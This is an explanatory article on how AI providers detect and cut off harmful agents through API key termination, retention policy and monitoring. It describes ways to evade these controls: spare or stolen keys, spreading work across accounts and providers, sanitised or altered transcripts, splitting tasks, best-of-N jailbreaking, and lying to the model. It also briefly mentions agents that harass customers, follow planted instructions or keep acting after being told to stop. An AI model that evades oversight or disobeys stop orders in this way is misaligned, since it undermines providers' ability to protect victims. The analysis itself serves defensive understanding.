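# Can API providers stop harmful AI agents by terminating keys?

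## How a hosted AI agent depends on its provider

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending an email. For most capable agents, a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google (the provider) runs the model on its own or rented servers and sells access to it through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The operator is the person or organisation that builds and runs the agent. Every request the operator's software sends includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the paying account. Termination means that the provider refuses all further requests from that key or account, which leaves the agent without a model to call.

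*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) calls hosted models the default way to deploy a capable agent. Operators avoid the cost and engineering work of running a model themselves, and they get the strongest models immediately. Criminals have the same reasons to use hosted models. The paper cites a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in an espionage campaign against roughly thirty targets, and a lone operator who combined Claude Code with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies. These incidents are evidence that some serious attackers use hosted models, but they don't establish what share of harmful agents run on them.

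### The agent loop

A language model only produces output and never runs anything on its own, according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. Its output may include a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and its arguments. The operator's code, known as the harness, runs the operation and sends the result back to the model in a new request. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or the exchange ends for some other reason.

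*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Importantly for termination, Codex sends the whole history with every request, including the original instructions and every earlier tool call and result. Each new prompt therefore begins with an exact copy of the previous one, until the conversation grows so long that the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

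Anthropic's *Build a tool-using agent* uses the example of scheduling a 30-minute meeting. Scheduling one with two colleagues might take five calls.

| Call | What the harness sends | What the model returns | What the harness does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, a list of tools, and the user's request to book half an hour with Alice and Bob on Tuesday | Tool call: read Alice's calendar | Reads the calendar |
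| 2 | All of the above, plus Alice's calendar | Tool call: read Bob's calendar | Reads the calendar |
| 3 | All of the above, plus Bob's calendar | Tool call: create an event at 10:00 | Creates the event |
| 4 | All of the above, plus confirmation of the event | Tool call: email both of them | Sends the email |
| 5 | All of the above, plus confirmation of the email | Final answer: the meeting is booked | Shows the answer and stops |

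If the provider revokes the key just after answering call 3, the harness still adds the event to the calendar, because it already has the tool call and needs nothing more from the provider to run it. When the harness sends call 4, it receives an error, so no email goes out to tell Alice and Bob about the meeting. Termination takes effect at the next request, but it does not undo what the harness has already done or stop programs the agent has started elsewhere.

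Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single user message, and the provider can refuse the request each time a result goes back to the model. When the provider runs the tool itself, it controls the action as well as the model. Anthropic, for example, executes web searches, page fetches and some code on its own servers, and one request can set off several of these before the harness gets a reply. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool-use traffic goes to tools that operators define and run.

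The error a harness receives when it is cut off depends on the reason. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists 401 for a malformed, revoked or expired key, 402 for a payment problem and 403 for a key without permission for the resource. However, the code doesn't always identify the reason. In *I was banned from Claude for scaffolding a CLAUDE.md file*, a developer who had left Claude Code working in the background recounts coming back to a 400 error with the message that the organisation "has been disabled".

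Retrying with a revoked key does not help, but retrying with a different one might. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code's error messages, an operator can have a script supply the key, and after a 401 or 403 error Claude Code runs the script again and retries with whatever key it returns. This feature is sensible for companies that change their keys often, but a script holding a second live key could also restart a session without anyone noticing the interruption.

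Such a session would pick up where it left off, because the harness stores the history. Bolin says that Codex resends everything partly to support customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after answering. The operator can also change the address to which Codex sends its requests, and can use any service that implements the same interface. Termination cuts an agent off from one provider's model but leaves its files, tools and record of the task on the operator's machine, where they can be used with another model.

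### Keys, workspaces and organisations

The key is the smallest unit of access that a provider can cut off. Anthropic's *Authentication* describes personal keys, which act as a particular user, and service account keys, which act as a non-human identity that an organisation sets up for shared or automated work. An older kind, the workspace key, isn't tied to any particular identity. A personal key stops working when its owner loses access to the organisation, but service account and workspace keys keep working after the employee who created them leaves. An administrator who suspects a leak can disable a key, which is reversible, or delete it permanently.

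API keys belong to workspaces, which some providers call projects. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, an organisation can have up to 100 workspaces by default, and every request runs in exactly one. Archiving a workspace permanently disables every key created for it. Mistral AI's *Granular control with Workspaces* describes a similar arrangement, in which the organisation is an umbrella account and each workspace has its own keys, members and costs.

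The organisation holds the billing account. Anthropic's servers attach the organisation's and workspace's identifiers to their responses, so a provider that can see a request can also identify the customer. Anthropic's *Admin API* lists five roles for people in the organisation, with different powers. They include a developer who can manage keys, a billing role and an administrator who can also manage users. The organisation also has a payment method. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues that authenticated payment ties an API's users to their identities and limits rogue actors. The argument concerns services that an agent might hire, such as robocalling, but a model API is also a paid service, so the reasoning seems to carry over if the card really belongs to the customer.

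Customers operate most of the controls just described, but the provider can also intervene at a higher level. *Beyond Training* (2026), a taxonomy of governance measures that apply while a model is in use, reports that Anthropic's Safeguards Team can throttle, suspend or terminate an entire organisation's access. It also reports that, as of May 2026, Anthropic had not published all of its enforcement criteria.

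Cutting off access at one level leaves the levels above it intact. If the provider revokes a single key, anyone with a developer role in the organisation can create a new one. If it archives a workspace, a key that works across several workspaces still works in the others. If it suspends a person's account, that person may have another. Anthropic tells Claude Code users whose account is on hold that they can keep working with another account or key that the hold does not affect.

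Some agents have no lasting key. Anthropic lets a program running in a company's cloud exchange proof of its identity for a short-lived token, and the client software fetches a new token before the old one expires. Refusing one token would achieve very little, so the provider has to refuse the identity that keeps obtaining them, or the organisation it belongs to. Operators can also reach the same models through Amazon's cloud service, AWS, which accepts only keys created in its own console.

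### Refusing inference and telling a model to stop

An instruction to shut down relies on inference, the act of running a model to produce a response. The instruction reaches the model as more text in the prompt, and the model may respond with a closing message or another tool call. Whether the agent stops depends on whether the harness passes the instruction on and how the model responds.

Once a provider terminates a key, its server rejects any request made with that key. The rejection happens before the model runs, so there is no output in which the model could comply or resist. The harness can ignore the error, but it has no new tool call to execute.

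When the model refuses a request, only that exchange ends. The key remains valid, so the harness can reword the request and send it again, whereas requests made with a terminated key fail however they are worded.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) makes a parallel argument about legal authority. It proposes a contractual kill switch that lets a user revoke an agent's authority to act. It also addresses two difficulties raised by the legal scholar Noam Kolt: an agent may be able to resist shutdown, and stopping it may require separate action against each of the sub-agents it has set to work. Revocation avoids both problems because every credential derived from the revoked one lapses with it.

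The paper says, though, that revocation may still depend partly on the agent's cooperation, and this also applies to model APIs. Revoking a key cuts off every sub-agent that shares it, but not a sub-agent with a key from another account. The model provider also cannot revoke the agent's passwords for email or cloud servers, because those come from other companies.

### Who is behind the agent

The same refusal has quite different effects depending on who is running the agent and whose key it uses.

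Often the operator of a harmful agent means well. Chocron and colleagues imagine a customer-retention agent that discovers that making customers feel guilty reduces cancellations and escalates to harassment, and a price-monitoring agent that floods another company's servers. An agent may also follow instructions planted in a web page and start sending out private data. In these cases the operator would probably want the agent stopped and would have little reason to evade the provider. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also belongs in this group, but the attacking agents came from an evaluation at OpenAI, so the operator and the provider were the same company.

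A malicious operator using its own account is harder to stop, because it wants the agent to keep running and can prepare to be cut off. Revoking the key is only a small inconvenience to such an operator, so the provider has to target the person or group behind the account. Each provider can also withdraw only its own models, and the attacker who targeted the Mexican government bodies used models from two providers.

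The malicious user may also be using a stolen key. Anthropic warns developers against putting a key in a web page's code, because anyone who uses the page can read it. The provider then attributes the thief's requests to an honest customer and bills that customer for them. The customer would want the provider to revoke the key, but suspending the customer's whole organisation would punish the victim of the theft.

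Finally, the operator may host the model itself, in which case the agent makes no calls that a provider could refuse. An agent that uses an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, may still depend on a provider. Companies such as Fireworks AI serve open-weight models through their own APIs and can refuse a customer just as Anthropic can.

### Five things that have to succeed

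For termination to stop a harmful agent and not merely interrupt it, the provider has to manage all of the following.

1. It has to see the agent. Only what crosses the API reaches the provider, which learns of the agent's dealings with the outside world through whatever the harness chooses to pass on.
2. It has to recognise the activity as harmful. A request to probe a network for weaknesses may look the same from a hired security tester as from a burglar.
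3. It has to trace the activity to an account. This is easy if the provider starts from its own traffic, since the key names the account, and hard if it starts from a victim's complaint. Hugging Face detected and contained the July attack by itself, but Chocron and colleagues report that the link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' investigations connected.
4. It has to cut the agent off, at a level of access that leaves the agent no other working key.
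5. It has to keep the agent off when the operator comes back with a new key, account or name.

The order of these steps can vary, since a victim's complaint may establish that an agent is harmful before the provider has looked at any of its requests. But a failure at any step is enough to leave the agent running or let it return, so modest weaknesses compound. If, hypothetically, each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work about 59% of the time. Real failures are unlikely to be independent. For example, an operator that spreads its work across many accounts makes its agent harder to detect, trace and keep off the service.

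The weak point also depends on who runs the agent. If a well-meaning operator's agent is faulty, it should be easy to keep off once the operator knows about the fault. If the key is stolen, the provider can trace every request correctly and still identify the wrong person.

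## What a provider can see in API traffic

A provider sees only the requests that an agent's harness sends, the model's answers, and the customer's account records. Suppose an operator's agent looks for weaknesses in computer networks. It has scanned one server, and the harness is now sending the results to the model to find out what to do next. The provider might receive or record the following.

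| Field | Example | What the provider learns |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | "You test Northgate Dental's servers. The client has approved all testing." | The purpose the operator claims |
| Tool definitions | A tool that runs any command on a Linux machine | The actions open to the agent |
| Message history | A request to find a way into the server at 203.0.113.14 | The task, and how it has changed |
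| Earlier tool calls | A command to list the server's open ports | The actions the model chose |
| Tool results | Two open ports and an outdated web server | Whatever the harness reports back, including text from files, web pages and other people's machines |
| Model settings | The model's name, a maximum answer length, high effort | How strong a model the operator wants, and how hard it should work |
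| API key | A key from the "testing" workspace | The workspace and organisation |
| Network address | A rented server in Frankfurt | Where the request came from, which may be far from the operator |
| Time | 03:12:40, eleven seconds after the last request | The agent's pace and working hours |
| Token counts (tokens are the fragments of text that models process) | 6,200 in, 140 out | The size and cost of the job |
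| Billing details | A company credit card | Who pays |

The harness supplies every field down to the model settings, so the provider has only the operator's claim that Northgate Dental agreed to the test. The provider looks up or measures the remaining fields, which are harder to fake, although the key may be stolen and the network address may belong to a relay.

OpenAI makes a related distinction between customer content, such as prompts and responses, and what it calls system data, which includes account information, usage statistics and billing. Most privacy promises cover only customer content.

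One key may also serve many people. A business with thousands of users can send all their requests through the same account. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes optional profiles in which such a business can register its customers, but the profiles contain no prompts or outputs.

### The growing transcript

In its basic form, a model API keeps no record of a conversation, so the harness resends the history with each request and the provider receives a progressively longer transcript.

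Suppose the first request contains 3,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000. The hundredth request then contains 102,000 tokens, and all hundred together contain 5.25 million. Almost all of that total is repetition, because the hundredth request includes everything in the other ninety-nine.

A provider that examines one request at a time and stores nothing can still see an agent's whole session up to that request. It cannot connect the session to others that the same operator started separately, perhaps from another account.

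However, the transcript comes from the operator, whose harness can delete a message or alter a tool result before resending the history. It may also be able to insert an answer the model never gave. Unless the provider kept the earlier request, it has nothing to compare the new one with.

Several common features change this picture, some more than others.

**Caching** makes little difference to what the provider sees. The provider doesn't have to repeat its calculations on the unchanged part of the prompt, but the harness still sends the full text. Anthropic keeps the intermediate results and cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of the text) in memory until the cache expires, and does not count this as storing the prompt. OpenAI may store encrypted intermediate results for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model.

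**Summaries** matter more because, after the harness or the provider compacts a long history, the provider receives only the summary and whatever follows it. When Anthropic does the summarising, it returns the summary to the harness and stores nothing. OpenAI also stores nothing from compaction if the customer has switched storage off.

A summary can leave out the fact that makes an agent's behaviour alarming. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after someone has told it to stop. Each later request contains evidence of the disobedience as long as the order is in the transcript, but if a summary omits the order, the same requests look like ordinary work.

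With **stored conversations**, the provider keeps a copy of the history, so the harness can send only the new part. Anthropic's message threads keep the conversation encrypted in memory and delete it within an hour of its last use. OpenAI's main interface for agents, the Responses API, stores response data for at least 30 days by default, and its separate Conversations API stores data until the customer deletes it.

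**Tools that run on the provider's servers** let the provider observe an action directly. If Anthropic's server fetches a web page, Anthropic can see the fetch and what it returned. Its code execution tool runs code on a temporary machine, and Anthropic keeps data from that machine for up to 30 days. Claude Managed Agents, a service that hosts whole agent sessions, normally keeps transcripts until the customer deletes them. But most tool calls go to the operator's own tools, as the previous section noted, and for those the provider sees only the request and the reported result. With Anthropic's computer use tool, for example, the harness captures and stores screenshots on the operator's side, and the provider sees only those that the harness sends to the model.

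### What the provider cannot see

A tool call in the model's output doesn't prove that the action took place. A person may have refused to approve the call, or the harness may have run the command against a simulated server. In the example above, the provider sees a report of two open ports, but an invented report would look the same. If the harness never makes another request, the provider gets no report at all.

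An agent's effects in the world are even harder for a provider to see. A provider can see that an agent drafted four hundred messages to a company's customers, but not that some customers felt harassed. Victims see the agent's actions but not the model calls behind them. Chocron and colleagues call this mismatch the observability gap. Closing it requires matching a victim's evidence to the provider's logs, which is a separate task from monitoring traffic.

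The provider also can't see work that doesn't involve its model. An agent might ask the model to write a program once, then run it ten thousand times without making another request. The operator can also give some steps to another company's model, as the attacker on the Mexican government bodies did, so each provider sees only part of the activity.

Finally, the operator can clean up a request before sending it. Chocron and colleagues describe a wrapper, a layer of code between the outside world and the API, that filters or paraphrases incoming material. The operator loses nothing by replacing "Northgate Dental" with "Client A", but can't hide the list of open ports from a model that has to choose which one to attack. Victims' names are the easiest details to remove, and what remains is likely to concern the method, because the model becomes less useful as the operator removes more.

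### Passing through, storing and reading

The machines that run the model receive every request in a form they can process, so whoever runs the service can scan it for misuse on arrival, whatever the customer's contract says about storage. Keeping a copy afterwards is a separate decision, and so is allowing an employee to read it.

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days. They can contain prompts, responses and the outputs of classifiers, which are small models that score traffic for signs of prohibited use. OpenAI can keep the logs longer if the law requires it or if the company reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people.

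Approved customers can exclude their content from these logs through either of two arrangements. Modified Abuse Monitoring doesn't affect the API's other features, so conversations the customer has chosen to store remain stored. Zero data retention also turns off storage in the main interfaces, even if a request specifies it. Customers can apply different settings to different projects. Under both arrangements, OpenAI still retains images that its scanner identifies as possible child sexual abuse material so that a person can review them.

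Anthropic's zero-retention contracts include exceptions for legal requirements and for content that its automated safety systems flag. If these systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years. It also keeps classifier results for zero-retention customers to enforce its usage policy. A provider with such a contract can therefore build a record of suspected misuse on an account, but it cannot go back and read a request that its classifiers missed.

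The contract also doesn't cover everything a customer sends. Anthropic has to enable it separately for each organisation. Zero-retention customers can still use features that need to store data, such as batch processing, which keeps data for 29 days, but anything they send through those features isn't covered.

Anthropic's ordinary retention policy is less clear. The same guide says Anthropic does not retain conversation content by default, but it also labels a 30-day setting "standard". When Anthropic introduced mandatory 30-day retention for its strongest models in 2026, it told direct customers without a zero-retention arrangement that nothing would change for them, which suggests it already kept their prompts for about 30 days.

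### The 2026 change for the most capable models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* has required 30-day retention of prompts and outputs for models that Anthropic considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. The first were Claude Fable 5, which is generally available, and Claude Mythos 5, which is limited to approved partners. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, versions 5.1 and 5.2 of both joined the list on 31 August and 9 November. Older and less capable models stay under the customer's existing terms.

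If a workspace with zero retention sends a request to Fable 5, the API returns an error. The customer can turn on retention for one workspace without changing the others, so a bank could use Fable for its public website and an older model for client files.

Anthropic says that none of its staff can read the retained conversations by default. If its automated systems flag a conversation, a small set of approved reviewers can read it, and a log that they cannot alter records every access. Anthropic automatically deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

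OpenAI chose not to impose a general rule of this kind, but after giving written notice, it can make particular models ineligible for an individual customer's zero-retention arrangement. Under one version, it keeps the content in encrypted logs that no person reviews unless the law requires it. Under the other, called Safety Retention, it can keep the requests that its classifiers flag and have staff read them. OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent what it calls severe risk activity.

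### Access through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

Many businesses use these models through a cloud company they already deal with, so a different company may hold the logs even if the model is the same. The table compares the main routes to Claude where data is retained.

| Route | Who controls retained data | Who monitors for abuse | What reaches Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Anthropic | Anthropic | All requests |
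| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic | All requests |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS | No prompts or outputs |
| Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google | Retained data stays in Google Cloud |
| Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Anthropic | All requests |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic | All requests |

Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running models from many developers, has changed its data-sharing policy since June. When Fable 5 launched, customers had to agree to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30-day retention and human review, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS's *Data retention* now describes the setting for agreeing to this as a legacy option that has no effect on sharing. AWS keeps Fable traffic inside its own systems for up to 30 days and may review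 it, but does not share it with Anthropic. For models such as Claude Opus 4.8, AWS retains nothing, regardless of the customer's setting.

AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days. For OpenAI's models, apart from some open-weight ones, it keeps only the traffic that its classifiers flag, also for up to 30 days, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. An attack made up of requests that each look innocent would therefore appear in the Fable logs but might not appear in the OpenAI logs at all.

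On Bedrock, AWS has to do much of the work that Anthropic does on its own API. If AWS finds a possible violation, it may email the account holder for an explanation and suspend access if it gets no reply. Anthropic cannot compare a suspicious session on its own platform with prompts on Bedrock. If an operator runs an agent through accounts on both, each company has only part of the agent's history.

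Google Cloud offers Claude in a Google-managed form and an Anthropic-managed form. In the Google-managed form, Google processes the data and, according to Anthropic, any retained prompts stay in Google's environment. Google Cloud keeps prompts and responses from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 30 days. The Anthropic-managed form follows the same retention policy as Anthropic's own API. Google Cloud also suggests that customers turn on their own 30-day logging to track misuse by their users.

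Microsoft says that Anthropic operates Claude and processes the data in Microsoft Foundry, even when a customer chooses to have the model hosted on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. InfoQ (2026) found in Microsoft's documentation that automatic safeguards can flag content for Anthropic to review, so some customer data can leave Azure. It also quoted a practitioner whose client, a large Dutch bank, bars the use of Claude through Foundry.

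Microsoft does its own monitoring of OpenAI's models on Azure. It stores the monitoring data in the geography the customer has chosen. Customers can apply for a modified form of monitoring in which no person reviews their content, but Microsoft warned in a 2025 version of its guidance that detection may then be less accurate.

### How much should a provider keep?

Because the transcript grows, logs are more useful to investigators, but they also put customers' confidential information at greater risk. An agent working on a legal case may send whole contracts and private letters back to the model as tool results. A month of its requests could contain much of the case file, repeated many times.

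Many businesses have legal duties that make such a store difficult to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports what the company heard from more than a hundred of them. A business has to notify its own customers and update contracts when it adds a new holder of sensitive data. Rules may also restrict who can see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers are not among those permitted.

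The law can also require a provider to keep stored data past its usual deletion date. In its response to The New York Times' demands for user data, OpenAI said that it removes API inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". Such a requirement doesn't affect prompts that the provider never stored. *Beyond Training* adds that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring the training of a model does not, and that the law on query monitoring lags behind the technology.

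The safety case rests on attacks that can't be detected from a single request. Anthropic's first example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the model's defences. Each attempt can be a new conversation, so its transcript doesn't include the earlier ones. Anthropic also cites state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where the pattern is visible only across many requests. Its other example is stolen credentials, which are hard to notice without a record of the real customer's usual behaviour.

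If classifiers catch most of the attempts in a best-of-N attack, the provider can count the flags on the account, and Anthropic keeps classifier results even under zero data retention. An espionage campaign is harder to find this way because its individual steps may never trigger a flag. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports a similar example from OpenAI, in which requests that each look like ordinary research turn out to be an attempted cyberattack when someone reads them together.

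Anthropic and OpenAI agree on this point, although they are competitors and took different positions on retention. But neither company's announcement gives a figure for how many attacks request-by-request screening would miss and stored data would reveal. Thirty days of retention is also a compromise, because it would cover a burst of attempts over a weekend, but a patient attacker could spread a campaign over several months.

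Both companies now propose to analyse traffic over time without letting their own staff read it. OpenAI previewed its system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but does not see the prompts.

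Anthropic calls its version Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. The alerts go to the customer, whose staff investigate them. This works well for a bank whose key has been stolen, since the bank wants to know about the misuse. A customer who was itself the attacker would ignore the alert, so the arrangement depends heavily on which customers Anthropic accepts. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply in both cases.

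Both designs sacrifice some accuracy. Anthropic acknowledges that a human reviewer helps to confirm real misuse and clear legitimate activity that the system wrongly flagged. Under OpenAI's design, staff may have only a category and a severity score when they decide whether to restrict a customer. The customer can support an appeal by sending the relevant prompts, but this gives up some of the privacy it signed up for.

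Until Anthropic's scheme is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal business applications. AWS says this exception lasts until 31 December 2026 on Bedrock. For those customers, Anthropic won't have the stored records that it says it needs to find the most sophisticated attacks. It can withdraw the exception in response to misuse, but it would have to detect that misuse without those records.

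OpenAI can impose Safety Retention on a customer it suspects, but it has to notify the customer in advance. An honest company can use the notice to move its sensitive work elsewhere, but a malicious one also learns that OpenAI is about to start keeping its flagged requests.

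## How providers detect harmful agents

To decide whether an agent is doing harm, a provider can score each request as the model answers, review whole sessions later, track warning signs on an account, or assign a person to investigate. Anthropic distinguished real-time classifiers from offline monitoring and threat intelligence in a May 2025 report on its safeguards, and OpenAI described a similar combination for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

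| Method | What it can catch | Delay | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers during the answer | Requests or answers that look harmful in themselves | Short enough to stop an answer partway | Extra computing, about 1% in one Anthropic system |
| Later review by models | Harm that appears only across many requests | The review follows the activity | A model has to read large amounts of traffic again |
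| Signals on an account | Repeated attempts and sudden changes | Until the signals reach a threshold | Little computing, but a mistake can affect a whole organisation |
| Human investigation | New methods, and campaigns spread over several accounts | Ten days in the GTG-1002 case below | Skilled staff, who need access to private data |

### Scoring requests as the model answers

The fastest method is a classifier that runs alongside the main model. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers made by giving Claude special instructions or training it further. Several can run at once, each detecting a different kind of misuse.

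Providers can respond to a flag without terminating the key. Anthropic can add instructions to the prompt to steer the model away from a harmful answer, or it can stop the answer. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes rerouting suspicious requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocks clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware, on its strongest models.

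Scoring all traffic takes much less computation than it used to. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of one system increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. The newer version adds about 1% and refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first screened all traffic with a lightweight classifier, which passed about 10% of it to a second classifier that took roughly three times as much compute to run. The first classifier still accounted for 77% of the total compute because it had to read everything. To reduce this, they replaced it with a probe, a small calculation on the numbers that the main model produces internally as it works. The probe adds almost no compute because the main model has already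 done most of the computation, and only suspicious exchanges go on to the stronger check.

These figures are for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which most customers have no reason to discuss. Requests about hacking are harder to judge. OpenAI gives the example of "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer who wants to fix the code or from someone planning to break into a system that runs it.

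Anthropic and OpenAI therefore collect evidence from outside the traffic. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber give approved security professionals more freedom to do security work. Approval establishes who the customer is, but not whether the owner of a particular server has agreed to a test.

Real-time scoring can also slow an agent down. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* explains that an extra automated check may delay a response, which continues if the check finds it safe. A notice about the check does not mean OpenAI has found a violation.

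An agent's latest request normally contains the whole session, so the classifier has plenty of context. However, an operator can split a harmful job across separate sessions so that each part looks harmless and no single request justifies a block. OpenAI says it has improved how Astra's safeguards handle context from multiple conversations, but providers mainly rely on later review to detect this kind of splitting.

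### Reviewing whole sessions

*Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how Anthropic reviews agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. In the paper's example, an agent that clicks a button on a website might be testing the site, or it might belong to a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The click is identical in both cases, so scoring each click separately can't distinguish them.

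Their system works in two steps. First, a model summarizes each request and its answer, which may contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens covering the user's intent and any real-world effects. Second, the model is given hundreds of these summaries in one prompt and writes a report on the overall pattern, usually for a single user, with a level of harm and citations to the interactions that support its conclusion. If a reviewer finds the report worrying, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of the others.

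Anthropic staff compared the first-step summaries with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for deciding whether the activity was harmful. The reports on overall patterns are harder to check because they involve more inference. Staff found them highly reliable in practice, but Sumers and colleagues give no percentage. The tests date from early 2025 and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence of how accurate the same method would be with a current model.

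This kind of review can find harms that nobody anticipated. The model had a list of harms to look for and an instruction to flag anything else plainly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not cover. Anthropic separately uses a tool called Clio to group conversations from many users by topic, which helps staff notice patterns across the service.

The main cost is reading the traffic a second time. An agent's later requests repeat the earlier ones, so a provider could save a great deal by summarising only the last one, unless the harness had compacted or altered the history. Sumers and colleagues don't report their system's cost or how soon a summary is ready. The provider must also either store prompts or summarise them before deleting them, so retention limits affect this method more than real-time scoring.

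Later review can clear conversations that a classifier wrongly flagged, as well as catch harmful ones it missed. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration built a classifier to detect harmful conversations about nuclear weapons. It caught 94.8% of the harmful synthetic test prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. On real traffic, however, it wrongly flagged conversations about Middle East news. When Anthropic's summarising system reviewed the flagged conversations together, it correctly identified them as discussions of current events.

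### Signals that build up over an account

Providers also track warning signs over time. Microsoft gives a higher abuse score to a customer who sends a large volume of seriously harmful content or repeatedly tries to jailbreak a model, because repetition suggests intent. Automated and human reviewers then check the flagged material.

OpenAI began sorting requests by risk when it introduced GPT-5. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high-risk level, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to GPT-5. The delay gives an honest business time to find one bad user among thousands, but it also gives a malicious operator up to a week's notice.

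OpenAI can act sooner when a model has strong hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that the company may suspend access once suspicious activity passes a threshold, and review the activity during the suspension. If a business attaches a separate identifier to each of its users, OpenAI can cut off only the user responsible, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests, presumably because it would have less to review afterwards. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still adjusting these systems, which may occasionally flag legitimate security work.

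A sudden change in behaviour is another signal. Anthropic compares spikes in an account's activity with typical usage, which could expose a thief who uses a stolen key differently from its owner. But a new account has no history to compare, and some thieves try to hide the change. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a political hacker who rotated among stolen keys so that the requests would blend in with the owners'.

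### Signs of automation

Nobody types several requests a second, so that rate is good evidence that a program is sending them. Work that continues through the night or runs in many parallel sessions also suggests automation. Automation is not evidence of harm, because it is the reason people use agents. A company might have an agent test its software overnight, or divide a large codebase among fifty agents working at once.

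The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, whose Chinese-speaking members probably live in Hunan province, ran its agents in all of these ways. Some searched for software vulnerabilities around the clock. Others worked in swarms, with a lead agent dividing each task among many sub-agents. Thirteen more collected material from websites on a schedule. A legitimate security company could run the same vulnerability search for its clients, and a market research firm might well use as many agents to collect material from websites.

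The group's work was harmful because it had no permission to enter the networks it attacked and it stole people's data. A provider can't see either fact from the timing of the group's requests. Timing is more useful for deciding which suspicious accounts to review first, since a fast agent can do more damage before its account is reviewed.

### Human investigation

Human investigators can follow evidence that classifiers haven't been trained to find. Anthropic's Threat Intelligence team compares the company's internal records with outside reports and monitors hacker forums, social media and messaging platforms. Anthropic also hires outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked credentials. If one of these firms finds a key for sale, Anthropic may be able to disable it before the buyer uses it.

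Investigators can also connect activity that looks unrelated. In the GTG-10007 case, Anthropic's staff linked break-ins, malware development and intelligence gathering to the same group, and identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company.

This work is slow and requires reading private conversations that may turn out to be innocent. Models can do some of the reading. Anthropic, for example, says it used Claude extensively to analyse the data in the GTG-1002 investigation.

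### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the Chinese state-sponsored group behind the Claude Code espionage campaign mentioned earlier. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

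A human operator entered a target. The group's software then gave instances of Claude separate technical tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and combined the results. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude did not have the context that would have shown what the tasks were for.

The operators also lied to Claude, claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and that it was taking part in defensive testing. The lie kept them undetected long enough to launch the campaign. A provider that read the sessions together would have had more reason to doubt the story, because few security firms have permission to test banks, chemical manufacturers and several countries' government agencies at the same time.

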